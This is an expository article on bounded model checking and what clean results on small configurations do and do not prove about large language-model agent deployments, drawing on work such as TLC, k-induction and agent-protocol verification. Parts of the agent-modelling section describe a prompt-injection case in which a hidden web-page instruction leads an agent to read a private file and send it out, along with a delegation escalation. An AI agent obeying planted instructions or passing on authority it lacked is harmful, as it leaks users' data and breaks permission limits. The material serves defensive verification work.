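# What bounded model checking of small configurations proves about large agent deployments

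## What a bounded check explores and what a clean result says

Model checking finds errors in a design by exhaustive search. An engineer describes a system as a finite set of situations and the steps between them, then writes down a condition that the system must meet. A program searches the possible sequences of steps for one that breaks the condition. A *bounded check* limits the size of the system, the number of steps, or both, such as two agents taking at most twelve steps. Most chip companies adopted the best-known form of the technique within three years of its invention in 1999, according to *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003). Researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to call and which work to hand on to other agents.

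Real deployments of such agents are too large for a program to search exhaustively. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, described a biology project at the AI company Anthropic that ran for 21.5 hours without human input. It used 949 agent sessions, not necessarily all at once, and agents opened new tasks along the way. Anyone who wants an exhaustive check of a system like that has to check a much smaller one and then decide what the result implies about the larger one.

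### States, runs and properties

A *state* is a complete snapshot of the model. A *transition* is a permitted step from one state to another, and a *run* is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows transitions. A state is *reachable* if some run leads to it.

In an example system, every agent has a permission level from 0 to 5 and starts at level 0. An agent may rise from level i to level i+1 only while another agent is at level i, as if a peer had to countersign each promotion. Level 5 is unsafe. All the agents follow the same rule, so one description, the *agent template*, covers them all. A *configuration* fixes how many copies of the template the model contains.

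With two agents, a state is a pair of levels, and only three of the 36 possible pairs are reachable. From (0,0), either agent can rise because the other is also at level 0, which leads to (1,0) or (0,1). Neither agent can rise after that, because each needs the other to be at its own level and they are now at different levels.

A *safety property* rules out something bad. The simplest kind is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. Here the invariant is "no agent is at level 5". Invariants for real agent software are similar. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) wrote eleven principles as invariants for the protocols AI agents use to call tools and delegate tasks. One requires that agent A delegate to agent B only what A could originally do itself. Another requires that no closed session leave working credentials behind.

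A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. A *counterexample* to a safety invariant is a finite run whose last state violates it. A finite run can't refute a liveness property, because the good event might still happen at the next step, so the counterexample has to be a run that enters a loop and repeats it forever without the good event. The two-agent permission system would fail the liveness property "some agent eventually reaches level 2" because it can stay in (1,0) forever, which is also why it is safe.

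### Two kinds of search

*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) presented TLC, a checker that visits states one at a time. TLA+ is a language for describing systems in mathematical formulas, mainly a formula Init for the initial states and a formula Next for the permitted steps. TLC keeps a record of every state it has met and a queue of states whose next states it has not yet generated. It takes the state at the front of the queue, generates every possible next state, and drops those it has already met. It tests the invariant on the new states and adds them to the back of the queue. If a new state breaks the invariant, TLC follows stored pointers back to an initial state and prints the run. If the queue runs empty, every reachable state has passed. For two agents in the permission example, TLC would examine (0,0), then (1,0) and (0,1), and stop.

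This procedure limits the size of the configuration but not the number of steps. A TLA+ description may allow any number of processors and message queues of any length, and the user then picks limits, such as three processors and at most three messages per queue. These limits on the number of objects of each kind are the *scope* of the check. TLC does not continue past a state that exceeds them, so it does not explore what happens after a fourth message joins a queue.

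Even within the scope, an "exhaustive" TLC search has a small chance of missing a state, because TLC saves space by recording a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats them as one and skips whichever comes later, though most such clashes would do no harm. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any clash is about four in a million for a search of 12 million states. It rises to about two in a hundred for 900 million states, the largest completed TLC search that Lamport, Matthews and colleagues report in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*.

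The other kind of tool lists no states at all. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, the paper that introduced bounded model checking in 1999, turned the search into one logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. The user fixes a *horizon* k, the largest number of steps to follow from the starting state. Write Init(s) for "s is an initial state", T(s,s′) for "one step leads from s to s′" and Bad(s) for "s violates the invariant". The formula for an invariant is then

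Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ Bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Some assignment makes it true exactly when a run of at most k steps reaches a bad state, and that assignment spells out the run.

In their 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues work through a small example. Two processes share a resource, and a state consists of two bits, one per process, with 1 meaning that the process is using the resource. Both start at 0, and 11 is the bad state. In the correct design, the system can only go from 00 to 01 or 10 and back again. The survey then adds a faulty step from 10 to 11. The formula has no solution for k = 1, but for k = 2 it has the solution s₀ = 00, s₁ = 10, s₂ = 11. The clean result at k = 1 is correct, but it misses the error because reaching 11 takes two steps.

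The formula also assumes that every state has at least one successor, which may be itself. The permission example violates this assumption because with two agents no run has two steps. For k = 2, the chain of transitions therefore cannot be satisfied, and the check would come out clean even if level 1 were the unsafe level. Adding a step in which nothing changes fixes this. TLC gives some protection because by default it reports any state without a successor as a deadlock.

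In practice, engineers raise k one step at a time, so the first counterexample they find is also a shortest one. They stop when they find a violation, when the solver runs out of time or memory, or when k reaches the completeness threshold, a number of steps large enough to settle the property for that configuration. In 2003, Biere and colleagues reported that the method typically outperformed older ones only up to 60 to 80 steps.

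"Bounded" can refer to a limit on the size of the configuration or on the length of runs. A completed TLC search of an invariant covers runs of every length in one small configuration. A SAT-based search, also of one configuration, covers only runs up to length k and does not by itself show that the invariant holds at step k+1. Readers cannot tell which search was run from a safety claim that mentions only "bounded model checking".

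### Why the configurations stay small

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can be in ten local states, two agents have 100 combinations, ten have 10¹⁰, and five hundred have 10⁵⁰⁰. These are upper limits. The reachable states can be far fewer, as the permission example shows, but nobody knows how many there are before searching.

In early work with TLC, Yu and colleagues needed 7.5 hours to check a model of a multiprocessor's memory protocol with about 12 million reachable states. According to Lamport and colleagues, the largest feasible configurations of that protocol had three processors, one cache line and two data values. At the same pace, 10¹⁰ states would have taken more than eight months. Computers are far faster now, but a tenfold gain in speed allows only one more agent with ten local states.

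A checker can explore fewer states when agents are interchangeable. The states (1,0) and (0,1) differ only in which agent is which, and TLC lets the user declare such symmetries so that it explores one representative of each group. Combinations then differ only in how many agents are in each local state. For ten agents with ten local states, this cuts 10¹⁰ combinations to 92,378. For 500 agents with the same ten local states, it still leaves about 6 × 10¹⁸, and it applies only if the agents are copies of one another. SAT solvers avoid listing states, but they can also need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

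Checking small configurations can still find real errors. One description of a processor's memory rules was so computationally demanding to explore that Yu and colleagues could search it exhaustively only with two processors, each issuing at most one request. They still found an error in the description. Results like this motivate the small-scope hypothesis, the empirical claim that most design errors show up in some small configuration.

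### The logical form of a clean result

Let M(n) be the model with n agents and P the invariant. Suppose a checker has searched every configuration from one agent to N agents, up to horizon k, and has found no violation. What it has proved is this:

for every n ≤ N, and every run s₀, s₁, …, sⱼ of M(n) with j ≤ k, P holds in sⱼ.

If the search exhausted the reachable states, the result holds without the condition j ≤ k. Nothing else follows from a clean result by logic alone. Someone who samples a thousand runs at random from a deployment can estimate how often similar runs fail. An exhaustive check gives certainty about the runs within its limits, but not even a rough estimate of how often runs beyond them fail.

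A check with exactly ten agents covers smaller numbers only if the surplus agents can stay idle without affecting the rest. Otherwise the engineer has to check each size separately. Extending the result from N agents to any larger number takes a separate argument, such as a cutoff theorem, which proves for certain kinds of system that a property holds at all larger sizes if it holds at every size up to some cutoff.

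M and P need as much scrutiny as N and k. If the real agents can take a step that the model lacks, the check doesn't cover it. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents set up bounded checks of program code. The system's "verified clean" verdict holds only relative to the specification, assumptions and simplifications used in the query. If the solver reports success but had no conditions to check, the system marks the result as inconclusive.

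A checker tests P only as written, and the formula may not mean what its author intended. Language models now write some of these formal descriptions, with mixed success. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That is only one benchmark, and a planning language differs from a language for invariants. But if a mistranslated property passes the check, nothing in the checker's output will reveal the mistake.

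### Why a counterexample is stronger

A clean result covers all runs within the check's limits, while a counterexample is a single run that violates the property. A counterexample shows that the model violates the property with that number of agents, and checking longer runs or larger configurations cannot change that. Whether the same failure occurs among 500 agents depends on whether the other agents can avoid interfering while it happens, which they can in many designs.

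A counterexample can result from a flaw in the model rather than in the system being checked. Zheng and Zhang use a separate category for violations that exist only because their formal description contained an unsupported assumption. Sun and colleagues give the example of a small function that reads four bytes from memory. The solver found an input with fewer than four bytes available. The function did fail on that input in isolation, but no caller within the program ever supplied such an input, so the system added the missing requirement to the function's specification and checked again.

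This weakness is tolerable because engineers can test a counterexample. It lists specific steps in order, and they can try those steps on the real software. Zheng and Zhang turned TLC's runs into 42 tests against working implementations of the protocols and confirmed violations there. A clean result has no such run to replay, so someone has to examine the model, the property and the limits to find out whether it carries over to the real system.

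The two-agent permission check is about as strong as a clean result on a fixed configuration can be. The search covers all three reachable states, so the invariant holds for runs of any length. But of the template's five promotions, only the one from level 0 to level 1 ever occurs. The check never exercises the other four because two agents cannot get far enough to use them, so it does not show whether three or more agents could reach level 5.

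## Building a model of language-model agents that can be checked

A language-model agent can produce far more texts than a checker could list. But the text changes nothing outside the conversation until a program acts on it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, that program is the host application. It sends the conversation to the language model, searches the reply for tool requests, and turns each request into a message with a fixed format, as Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systematization of Knowledge*. A finite model can begin at that point, leaving out the wording and keeping the requests and their effects.

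### States and actions

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its running example on an attack that the security company Snyk described. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page. A hidden instruction on the page enters the language model's context with the rest of the text. The agent then reads a private file with a second tool and sends the contents to the attacker with the tool that fetched the page.

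A formal model of this attack needs only a few variables: whether untrusted content has entered the context, which tools the host may call, whether the host has read a local file, and whether data has left. The file-reading step depends on the context and the available tools, and it sets local_file_read to true. The model can represent every possible hidden instruction with a single yes-or-no value.

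The property being checked determines what else belongs in the state. Checking that no closed session leaves working credentials behind requires the status of each session and each credential, but not the content of any message. Zheng and Zhang needed only two counters for their rule that every operation must leave an audit record, with the invariant that the number of records is at least the number of messages. Delegation requires recording what each agent could originally do and what each agent has passed to each other agent. Leaving something out of the state can hide a failure. For example, if agents share a notes file and the model has no variable for it, no run can include one agent saving an instruction there that another later obeys.

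The modeller also has to decide who can take each step. Zheng and Zhang separate *protocol actions*, which the specification permits, from *environment actions*, which happen without malice, such as a credential expiring. In *adversary actions*, an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output, forges a description of what a tool can do, or passes on more authority than an agent received. If the checker finds no violation, that result covers only the attacks that the modeller included. If it finds a counterexample, the labels show whether an attacker is needed. In one MCP run that Zheng and colleagues found, a session opens and closes while its credential stays valid, and no attacker is involved.

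### Letting the language model do anything

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the language model. Wherever it could request an action, the formal model allows every action in its vocabulary, and the checker explores them all. In the permission example from the previous section, whenever the rules let an agent rise a level, the checker explores that step, whether or not a real agent would take it. Such a formal model is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more.

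For a safety property, if the checker finds no violation in an over-approximation, that result carries over to the real system. Every real starting state must correspond to a starting state of the model, every real step to a permitted step or to no change, and every real violation to a model state that breaks the invariant. Every real run then has a matching run in the model. If a real run ended in a violation, its matching run would too, and the checker would have found it. The argument applies only to systems with the same number of agents as the model and, if the check had a horizon, only to runs whose matching runs fit within it.

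*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses the same idea in proofs. Its theorems hold for every function that could supply the language model's replies, including the live model. Dantas and colleagues' survey of 38 studies includes AgentVerify, a system that places the language model inside a finite-state machine as an unrestricted source of choices. They note that AgentVerify uses one machine for the whole system instead of treating the agents as concurrent processes, so it does not show how to handle a large team.

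This treatment makes the result independent of the language model. A company can install a new version of the model without repeating the check if the host, tools and permissions stay the same. But only rules that the surrounding software enforces can pass. If the rule against reading private files exists only in the agent's prompt, the checker will immediately find a run that breaks it.

Many of these counterexamples are false alarms, because the real language model would rarely or never take such steps. Checking liveness properties produces even more false alarms. If an agent may always choose to do nothing, the checker cannot prove that any request will be answered. The engineer has to assume that agents eventually act, and a passing result then depends on that assumption.

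A model that leaves out some of what agents can do is more dangerous than one that raises false alarms. For example, an agent that can run shell commands can change files, copy credentials or start more agents. To be an over-approximation, the model must let "run a command" have every effect that a command could have on the model's variables, rather than only set a flag. Many invariants will then fail.

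A model of what agents are supposed to do gives a weaker guarantee. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) had an agent write coordination protocols for 48 tasks and repair them with counterexamples from TLC, the TLA+ checker, until all 48 passed. They turned each agent's part of the protocol into a prompt and ran the agents under a monitor that rejected coordination steps outside the protocol's structure. Agents using the verified protocols still got stuck, waiting for one another or looping without progress, at a rate of 14.1%, compared with 31.1% for unverified protocols. This is likely in part because the monitor cannot make an agent take the right step after rejecting a wrong one.

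### A fixed workflow graph

Some software frameworks restrict the agent from outside. The developer lays out the work as a graph. Its nodes are steps, such as a language-model call, a tool call or a human approval, and its edges show which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts such graphs automatically from four frameworks. To check that a human approves every use of a sensitive tool, the program removes the approval nodes and searches from the entry point. If it can still reach the tool, the path is a counterexample.

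For rules about the order of events, the program pairs each node with the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, so the search covers paths of every length. The largest case in the study needed only 24 pairs. In one workflow, the search found a path on which no human reviewed an email draft. None of ten random test runs of the same workflow had taken that path.

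A clean result applies to the running system if the framework confines the agents to the graph, the extraction is correct, and nobody changes the graph during the run. Extraction can go wrong in small ways. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the program identifies an approval step by the word "human" in its name. It raises a false alarm if the developer calls the step "manager review", and it could accept an automated step that has "human" in its name.

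The analysis can also miss problems in parallel work, because Xavier and colleagues define a run as a single path through the graph. One of their policies requires the software to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. Fetching and anonymising may be adjacent on one path, but in a real run several steps from another branch may come between them.

The program also raises false alarms because it treats every conditional branch as possible, even when the actual conditions rule it out. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Ten of their 18 test workflows had no human approval step, but some of those tasks were arguably too low-risk to need one. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so these figures do not show how often real workflows fail.

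The main limitation for large deployments is that most production agents, according to Dantas and colleagues, generate their plans as they go instead of following a fixed graph, and no one can check a plan before it exists. In a system like the biology project with 949 agent sessions, a workflow graph could cover the fixed parts, such as the approval process for a dangerous tool, but not the tasks that agents opened along the way.

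### A probabilistic model learned from recorded runs

An engineer can also estimate how often agents fail, not just whether they can. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe each state by which of a few conditions are true. For a simulated household agent that must not leave a stove unattended, the conditions are that the stove is on, that the agent is in the kitchen, and that a time limit has passed. They record runs and count how often one combination of conditions follows another. In their example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%. These frequencies define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A probabilistic checker can then compute the chance of reaching the unsafe combination.

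Rare failures are hard to model from recorded runs. If a step never occurs in them, its estimated probability is zero, and the checker treats it as impossible. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary observation for every transition that the domain allows. Suppose the agent left some state ten times, and four next states are possible. A next state that never occurred then gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. If the true probability is much lower, this greatly exaggerates the danger.

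The outcome is an estimate with a margin of error. Wang and colleagues calculate how many runs would put the estimate within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. They need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving scenarios and, under a stronger guarantee, 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. They used 30 runs per scenario because they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the model. Even a margin of 0.1 would be wide for a safety claim, because an estimate of zero would be compatible with a true failure rate of 10%, or about 50 failures in 500 runs.

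More data also cannot repair a poor choice of conditions. An agent's next action may depend on its whole conversation, but the chain treats two states as identical if they satisfy the same conditions, even if their histories differ. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bounds do not cover this mistake. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds a test of fit, which compares the number of steps in the recorded runs with the number the fitted chain predicts. The chain passed for all seven agent frameworks. That supports its predictions about timing, but it doesn't show that history is irrelevant or reveal failures absent from the recordings. An attacker can also choose inputs unlike any in the recorded runs.

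The method's false-alarm rate depends on the warning threshold the engineer sets. Wang and colleagues tested this on safe runs of self-driving software, which did not use a language model. The method raised no false alarms when it was set to warn if the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 30%. The false-alarm rate rose to 75% with a 50% threshold and 100% with a 70% threshold.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) queries the language model in every reachable state of a modelled environment, instead of sampling, and adds only the selected action to the formal model. The result is exact for that environment, with no false alarms from actions the language model would not select. But the language model must run with a fixed random seed and base its answer only on the current state. Agents that act on a long conversation do not meet the second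 requirement, and the check must be repeated for each new version of the language model.

### AgentThread: from specification to real software

Zheng and colleagues published AgentThread in June 2026 as a successor to AgentRFC, an earlier framework by Zheng and Zhang. AgentThread comes close to the unrestricted treatment because it models how text affects authority and tool use without predicting what a language model would write. It covers five protocols, including MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents delegate work to one another.

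The researchers collect the specifications, data formats and reference code by hand. They then use machine assistance to extract every clause that affects behaviour into a record of its source and its force (must, should, may or not specified). Validators reject any record whose source passage is not in the document. The MCP documents yielded 37 clauses, which led to 11 kinds of step and seven properties. A compiler translates the records into TLA+. If a clause has more than one reading, the formal model allows every reading, so the search covers them all.

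TLC checks each invariant separately, so that a violation of one does not stop the search for violations of the others. Hand-written adapters turn the steps of a counterexample into calls to the real software, and the test evaluates the same property after each step. The researchers ran 80 tests, some of which only inspect the code to confirm that it has no mechanism to enforce a property.

The configurations are small. The A2A model has four agents, three capabilities and eight messages, and the MCP model has three sessions, three tools and eight messages. The researchers also set an operation bound of 12, so a pass covers only runs of at most 12 operations. Such limits are typical of the field. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

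Eleven checks on five protocols give 55 combinations. Of these, 35 produced findings at the level of the specification, ten passed, and ten did not apply or went unchecked. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35. The findings include both violations of a specification and gaps in its design. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise tool output, so the reference software violated it by letting five malicious inputs through unchanged. A2A's specification sets no limits on how far agents may delegate, so its delegation failure is a design gap.

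That failure can occur with three agents and two delegations. Suppose agent A may read a customer database and agent B may not. A delegates the right to B for one task, and B passes that right on to agent C. B could not originally read the database, so the second delegation violates AgentRFC's invariant that agents may delegate only what they could originally do themselves. In the run that TLC found, the attacker makes the second delegation.

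Tests on A2A's software confirmed the weakness. The same weakness exists in a deployment of 500 agents that follows the same rules, because the other 497 cannot block the second delegation. However, the invariant compares the delegation only with B's original rights, so it would also flag a transfer that A had approved.

Zheng and colleagues then built eight models that each combine protocols through a *bridge*, a program that carries information from one protocol to the other. They checked 43 security obligations and found counterexamples to 30. In the model that combines MCP and A2A, a malicious tool output reaches the bridge, which gives an A2A agent more authority than it originally had, and neither protocol's log contains the whole sequence.

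The evidence for these failures is weaker than for the single protocols. Neither specification defines how a bridge must behave, so the researchers often had to supply it themselves, and a real bridge that filters content might not fail in the same way. They ran implementation tests for only two of the eight combinations, neither of which was MCP with A2A. The share of 30 out of 43 also depends on which obligations they counted. Twelve of the 43 are controls that check whether the bridge stays within its stated powers. In AgentRFC, 20 of 21 composition invariants had failed.

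### What larger constants would add

Zheng and colleagues justify their small constants by noting that each model contains every part the reported attacks need. They write that larger constants "add symmetric interleavings but are not needed to witness these findings". An interleaving is an order in which different agents take their steps. Two interleavings are symmetric if they differ only in which of several identical agents does what.

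The argument is sound for the violations TLC found, because TLC has already produced the run and more agents would mostly produce the same run under other names. It doesn't show that the obligations that passed also hold in larger configurations, which can contain states that are not copies of smaller ones. In the permission example, two agents never get past level 1, but three can go from (0,0,0) to (1,0,0), then to (1,1,0) and (2,1,0). Renaming the agents in the two-agent states never produces a state with an agent at level 2.

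The same can happen in a delegation protocol. With four agents, a chain that never returns to an earlier agent has at most three delegations. Suppose the software cancels a right by following the chain but stops after three delegations. Every check with four agents would pass, but in a chain of five, the last agent would keep a right it should have lost. Similarly, a model with eight messages cannot show what happens when a ten-message queue overflows.

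Raising only one of the limits may achieve little. For example, if each operation involves one acting agent, a check with twenty agents and a limit of twelve operations leaves at least eight agents idle in every run.

The choice of constants also favours known attacks. Zheng and colleagues note that the incidents they cite needed only one tool per server or a single exposed endpoint. That is a good reason to expect small models to reproduce similar attacks, but it gives little information about attacks that need more parts. The researchers describe TLC as a bounded generator of counterexamples and warn against reading their results as "proofs for unbounded systems". Zheng and Zhang gave a similar warning about AgentRFC, whose models had two or three agents. The ten single-protocol checks and 13 composition obligations that passed could therefore still fail in larger configurations.

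Some of those passes cover even less because, to keep the search manageable, several combined models reduce MCP to a single session or a single path for a tool's response. A pass on one of these models misses some behaviour that even two small protocols could produce together.

Zheng and colleagues combined protocols only in pairs. They explain that adding a third would multiply the number of states and make it harder to see which bridge caused a failure. These are good practical reasons, but checking pairs can miss failures that need all three protocols. Suppose the invariant requires every file change to have a record of the user's consent, an audit log, or both, and one bridge loses the consent record while another loses the audit log. Each pair would pass because one record survives, but a request that crossed both bridges would lose both records and violate the invariant.

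## How many steps are enough

The AgentThread checks covered runs of at most 12 operations. That limit is safe only if no violation can first appear after step 12, but one can in the permission example. An agent may leave a level only while another agent stays there, so a level never empties once an agent has reached it. When one of six agents reaches level 5, the other five must therefore be on levels 0 to 4, one on each. The six levels add up to 0+1+2+3+4+5 = 15. All the agents start at level 0 and each move raises one agent by one level, so the violation takes exactly 15 moves and a 12-step check would miss it.

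With five agents, the same 12 steps are more than enough. The agents get stuck on levels 0 to 4 after 1+2+3+4 = 10 moves, so the check follows every run to its end and proves that no agent can reach level 5. The checker prints the same message in both cases. To tell them apart, an engineer has to know the number of steps after which no new states can appear.

### Diameters and completeness thresholds

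Every reachable state has a shortest run that leads to it, and the *reachability diameter* is the length of the longest of these runs. It is 10 for five agents and 15 for six. If any reachable state breaks the invariant, some run reaches that state within the diameter, so a check that finds no violation up to that depth proves the invariant for runs of every length.

The *recurrence diameter* is the length of the longest run from the start that never visits the same state twice. It is at least as large as the reachability diameter, because a shortest run never repeats a state. A SAT solver can find it by checking for longer and longer runs whose states all differ, until none exists. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) calls both diameters "initialized", because it uses the plain terms for paths between any two reachable states.

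The two diameters are equal in the permission example because levels only rise, but in other systems they differ greatly. Suppose agents share a file of 20 yes-or-no entries, and any agent can rewrite the whole file in one step. Any other set of entries can be reached from the blank file in one step, so the reachability diameter is 1. But a run can pass through all 2²⁰ sets of entries without repeating one, so the recurrence diameter is 1,048,575. *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024) describes the recurrence diameter as a very imprecise upper bound for this reason.

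Checking liveness properties requires the larger number, because a run that violates "some request eventually gets an answer" may go through many different states before it loops back to an earlier one. For properties of this simple form, Clarke and colleagues give the recurrence diameter as the number of steps to check.

A *completeness threshold* is any horizon long enough to settle a given property for a given configuration. The reachability diameter is a completeness threshold for every invariant, but it may be larger than necessary. With 500 agents in the permission example, one agent stays on each of levels 0 to 4 and the other 495 can all rise to level 5. That takes 2,485 moves, which is the diameter, but the first violation still occurs after 15 moves.

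Clarke and colleagues point out that finding the smallest threshold is no easier than deciding whether the property holds. The smallest threshold is the length of the shortest counterexample if the property is false, and zero if it is true, because then even a check of no steps would give the right verdict. Clarke and colleagues therefore look for overestimates that depend only on how the states are connected, not on which are bad.

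Even the overestimates are hard to compute. According to *Structure-Aware Computing*, existing methods for finding the reachability diameter essentially compute the set of all reachable states, and an engineer who has that set could test the invariant on each state directly. Finding the longest path without repetition is NP-complete in the number of states, so no known method is fast in every case, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The threshold can be about as large as the number of states. For example, a 30-bit counter that goes up by one at each step takes about a billion steps to reach its maximum.

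Research on such thresholds for ordinary program code is recent. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (Reinhard, 2024) presented the first study of them for proofs that a program never accesses invalid memory. It covers programs that go through arrays without allocating or freeing memory, and characterises the thresholds only for simple classes of these programs.

### Searching until no new state appears

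For a small configuration, an engineer can avoid choosing a horizon by letting TLC run until it finds no new states. Six agents have 46,656 combinations of levels, of which 4,683 are reachable. All the violations are in the last layer, 15 moves from the start, so TLC would check the other 3,963 reachable states first. If the engineer declares the agents interchangeable, only 32 reachable states remain. With five agents, TLC would stop after 541 states without finding a violation, and the depth of the last layer, 10, would be the reachability diameter.

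A case at Amazon shows how many steps a real error can take to appear. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes the checking of DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. Rath, who designed its replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms, had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. The team had also run long stress tests on real hardware, and Rath had written detailed informal proofs that caught several early bugs.

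Rath then wrote a 939-line TLA+ description and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. A small, complicated part of the algorithm passed. When Rath checked the broader algorithm, TLC found that a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with other processing, could lose data. The shortest run leading to this error had 35 high-level steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. According to the 2015 version of the article, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Rath was convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it either.

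A 12-step check of the same model would have passed. The rarity of such a sequence is not a good reason to ignore it, because Amazon's engineers had seen in operation many combinations of events that were at least as complicated. Other projects cannot simply copy the 35-step horizon, because the count depends on how a model defines a step. A model that treats sending and receiving a message as two steps needs a longer horizon than one that treats them as a single step. To interpret a safety claim about "12 steps", a reader therefore needs to know what counts as a step.

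### Proof by k-induction

Induction can prove an invariant without visiting the reachable states. The *base case* is that every initial state satisfies the invariant. The *inductive step* is that from any state satisfying the invariant, reachable or not, every permitted step leads to a state that also satisfies it. If both hold, no run can break the invariant.

Many true invariants fail this test. With five agents, "no agent is at level 5" is true, but one promotion leads from (4,4,0,0,0), which satisfies it, to (5,4,0,0,0), which does not. The first state can never arise, because levels 1 to 3 are empty, but the inductive step also covers unreachable states. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2026) illustrate the same problem with a five-state example in which an unreachable state satisfies the property and leads to a state that violates it.

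Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, developed stronger forms of induction. In *k-induction*, the base case is an ordinary bounded check showing that the first k states of every run satisfy the invariant. The inductive step then assumes k good states in a row instead of one. In the notation of the first section, the solver looks for a solution to

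T(s₀,s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ ¬Bad(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬Bad(sₖ₋₁) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

where ¬ means "not". Init is missing because the chain may start anywhere. If the formula has no solution and the base case holds, the invariant holds forever. If it has a solution, the engineer raises k and tries again.

The states in the chain also have to differ from one another. Otherwise, in a model that allows a step in which nothing changes, the solver could repeat (4,4,0,0,0) any number of times before the promotion that violates the invariant, and no k would be large enough. With this restriction, every true invariant of a finite model can be proved with some k, because a chain without repetition cannot be longer than the number of states.

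That k may be large. Suppose all five agents start on level 1, which can't happen in a real run. They can then reach level 5 on the tenth move, so the inductive step fails up to k = 10 and succeeds only at k = 11. By then the base case covers runs of up to ten steps, which is every run that five agents have, so induction saves no work. Clarke and colleagues note that k can be as large as the completeness threshold in the worst case, and that the method works only for properties that reduce to invariants.

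*Strengthening* the invariant can make the proof much shorter. The engineer adds a condition, such as "if an agent is on level i, every lower level has at least one agent", that rules out the unreachable states. This condition holds at the start, when all agents are on level 0. A promotion from level i preserves it, because another agent stays behind on level i and the levels below already had agents. So ordinary induction, with k = 1, proves the new condition. With five agents, no agent can be on level 5, since that would require five others below it.

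The engineer has to think of the condition, but can learn from the chain of states that each failed attempt produces by checking whether its first state can occur. If it can't, the reason is a candidate for the next condition. If it can, the chain is the end of a real counterexample.

An exhaustive search needs no such insight and always finishes on a finite model, given enough time and memory. But it has to record every reachable state, which is impossible for most models with hundreds of agents. Induction doesn't record states, and the strengthened proof has to cover only one step at a time, however long the system runs. For a small configuration, it makes sense to let TLC finish. If the search is too large, strengthening the invariant is usually more useful than raising the horizon from 12 to 20, which would still leave longer runs unchecked.

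### Runs that stay short however many processes there are

In the 15 moves to level 5, five agents can rise from level 0 to level 1 while the sixth stays behind, then four can rise to level 2, three to level 3, two to level 4 and one to level 5. If a group making the same move counts as one step, the violation takes five steps, whether there are six agents or 500.

*On the Completeness of Bounded Model Checking for Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Konnov, Veith and Widder, 2014) applies this idea to a whole class of algorithms that let many computers coordinate even when some of them crash or send false messages. Each process waits until it has received enough messages of some kind and then acts. The paper bounds the length of the runs that need checking, and the bound does not depend on the number of processes.

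*Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with a broadcast algorithm. The algorithm runs on n processes, at most t of which are faulty, and n is greater than 3t. A process that has the broadcast message sends an "echo" to all the others. A process without it sends an echo after receiving t+1 echoes, because at least one of those must come from a correct process. A process accepts the message after receiving n−t echoes.

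The number of echoes sent never goes down, so once a threshold is crossed, it stays crossed. The two thresholds therefore divide any run into at most three stretches. The same rules are available throughout a stretch, so neighbouring steps can swap places without changing the final state. These swaps bring all uses of the same rule together. The last part of the method, *acceleration*, merges these uses into one step that any number of processes take at once. In an example from the survey, eight separate moves in mixed order become four accelerated steps.

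The model of this algorithm has eight rules. A reordered run therefore needs at most eight accelerated steps in each of three stretches, plus two steps that cross the thresholds, or 26 in total. The solver treats the number of processes taking each step as an unknown, along with n and t. If it finds no violation in these short runs, there is none in runs of any length with any permitted number of processes.

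The method requires all correct processes to follow the same finite set of rules. Those rules may depend on how many messages there are but not on who sent them, and the message counts must never fall. The basic version determines which states the system can reach. Checking other safety properties or liveness properties may require applying each rule two or three times per stretch, and the method covers only those that can be expressed in a restricted language.

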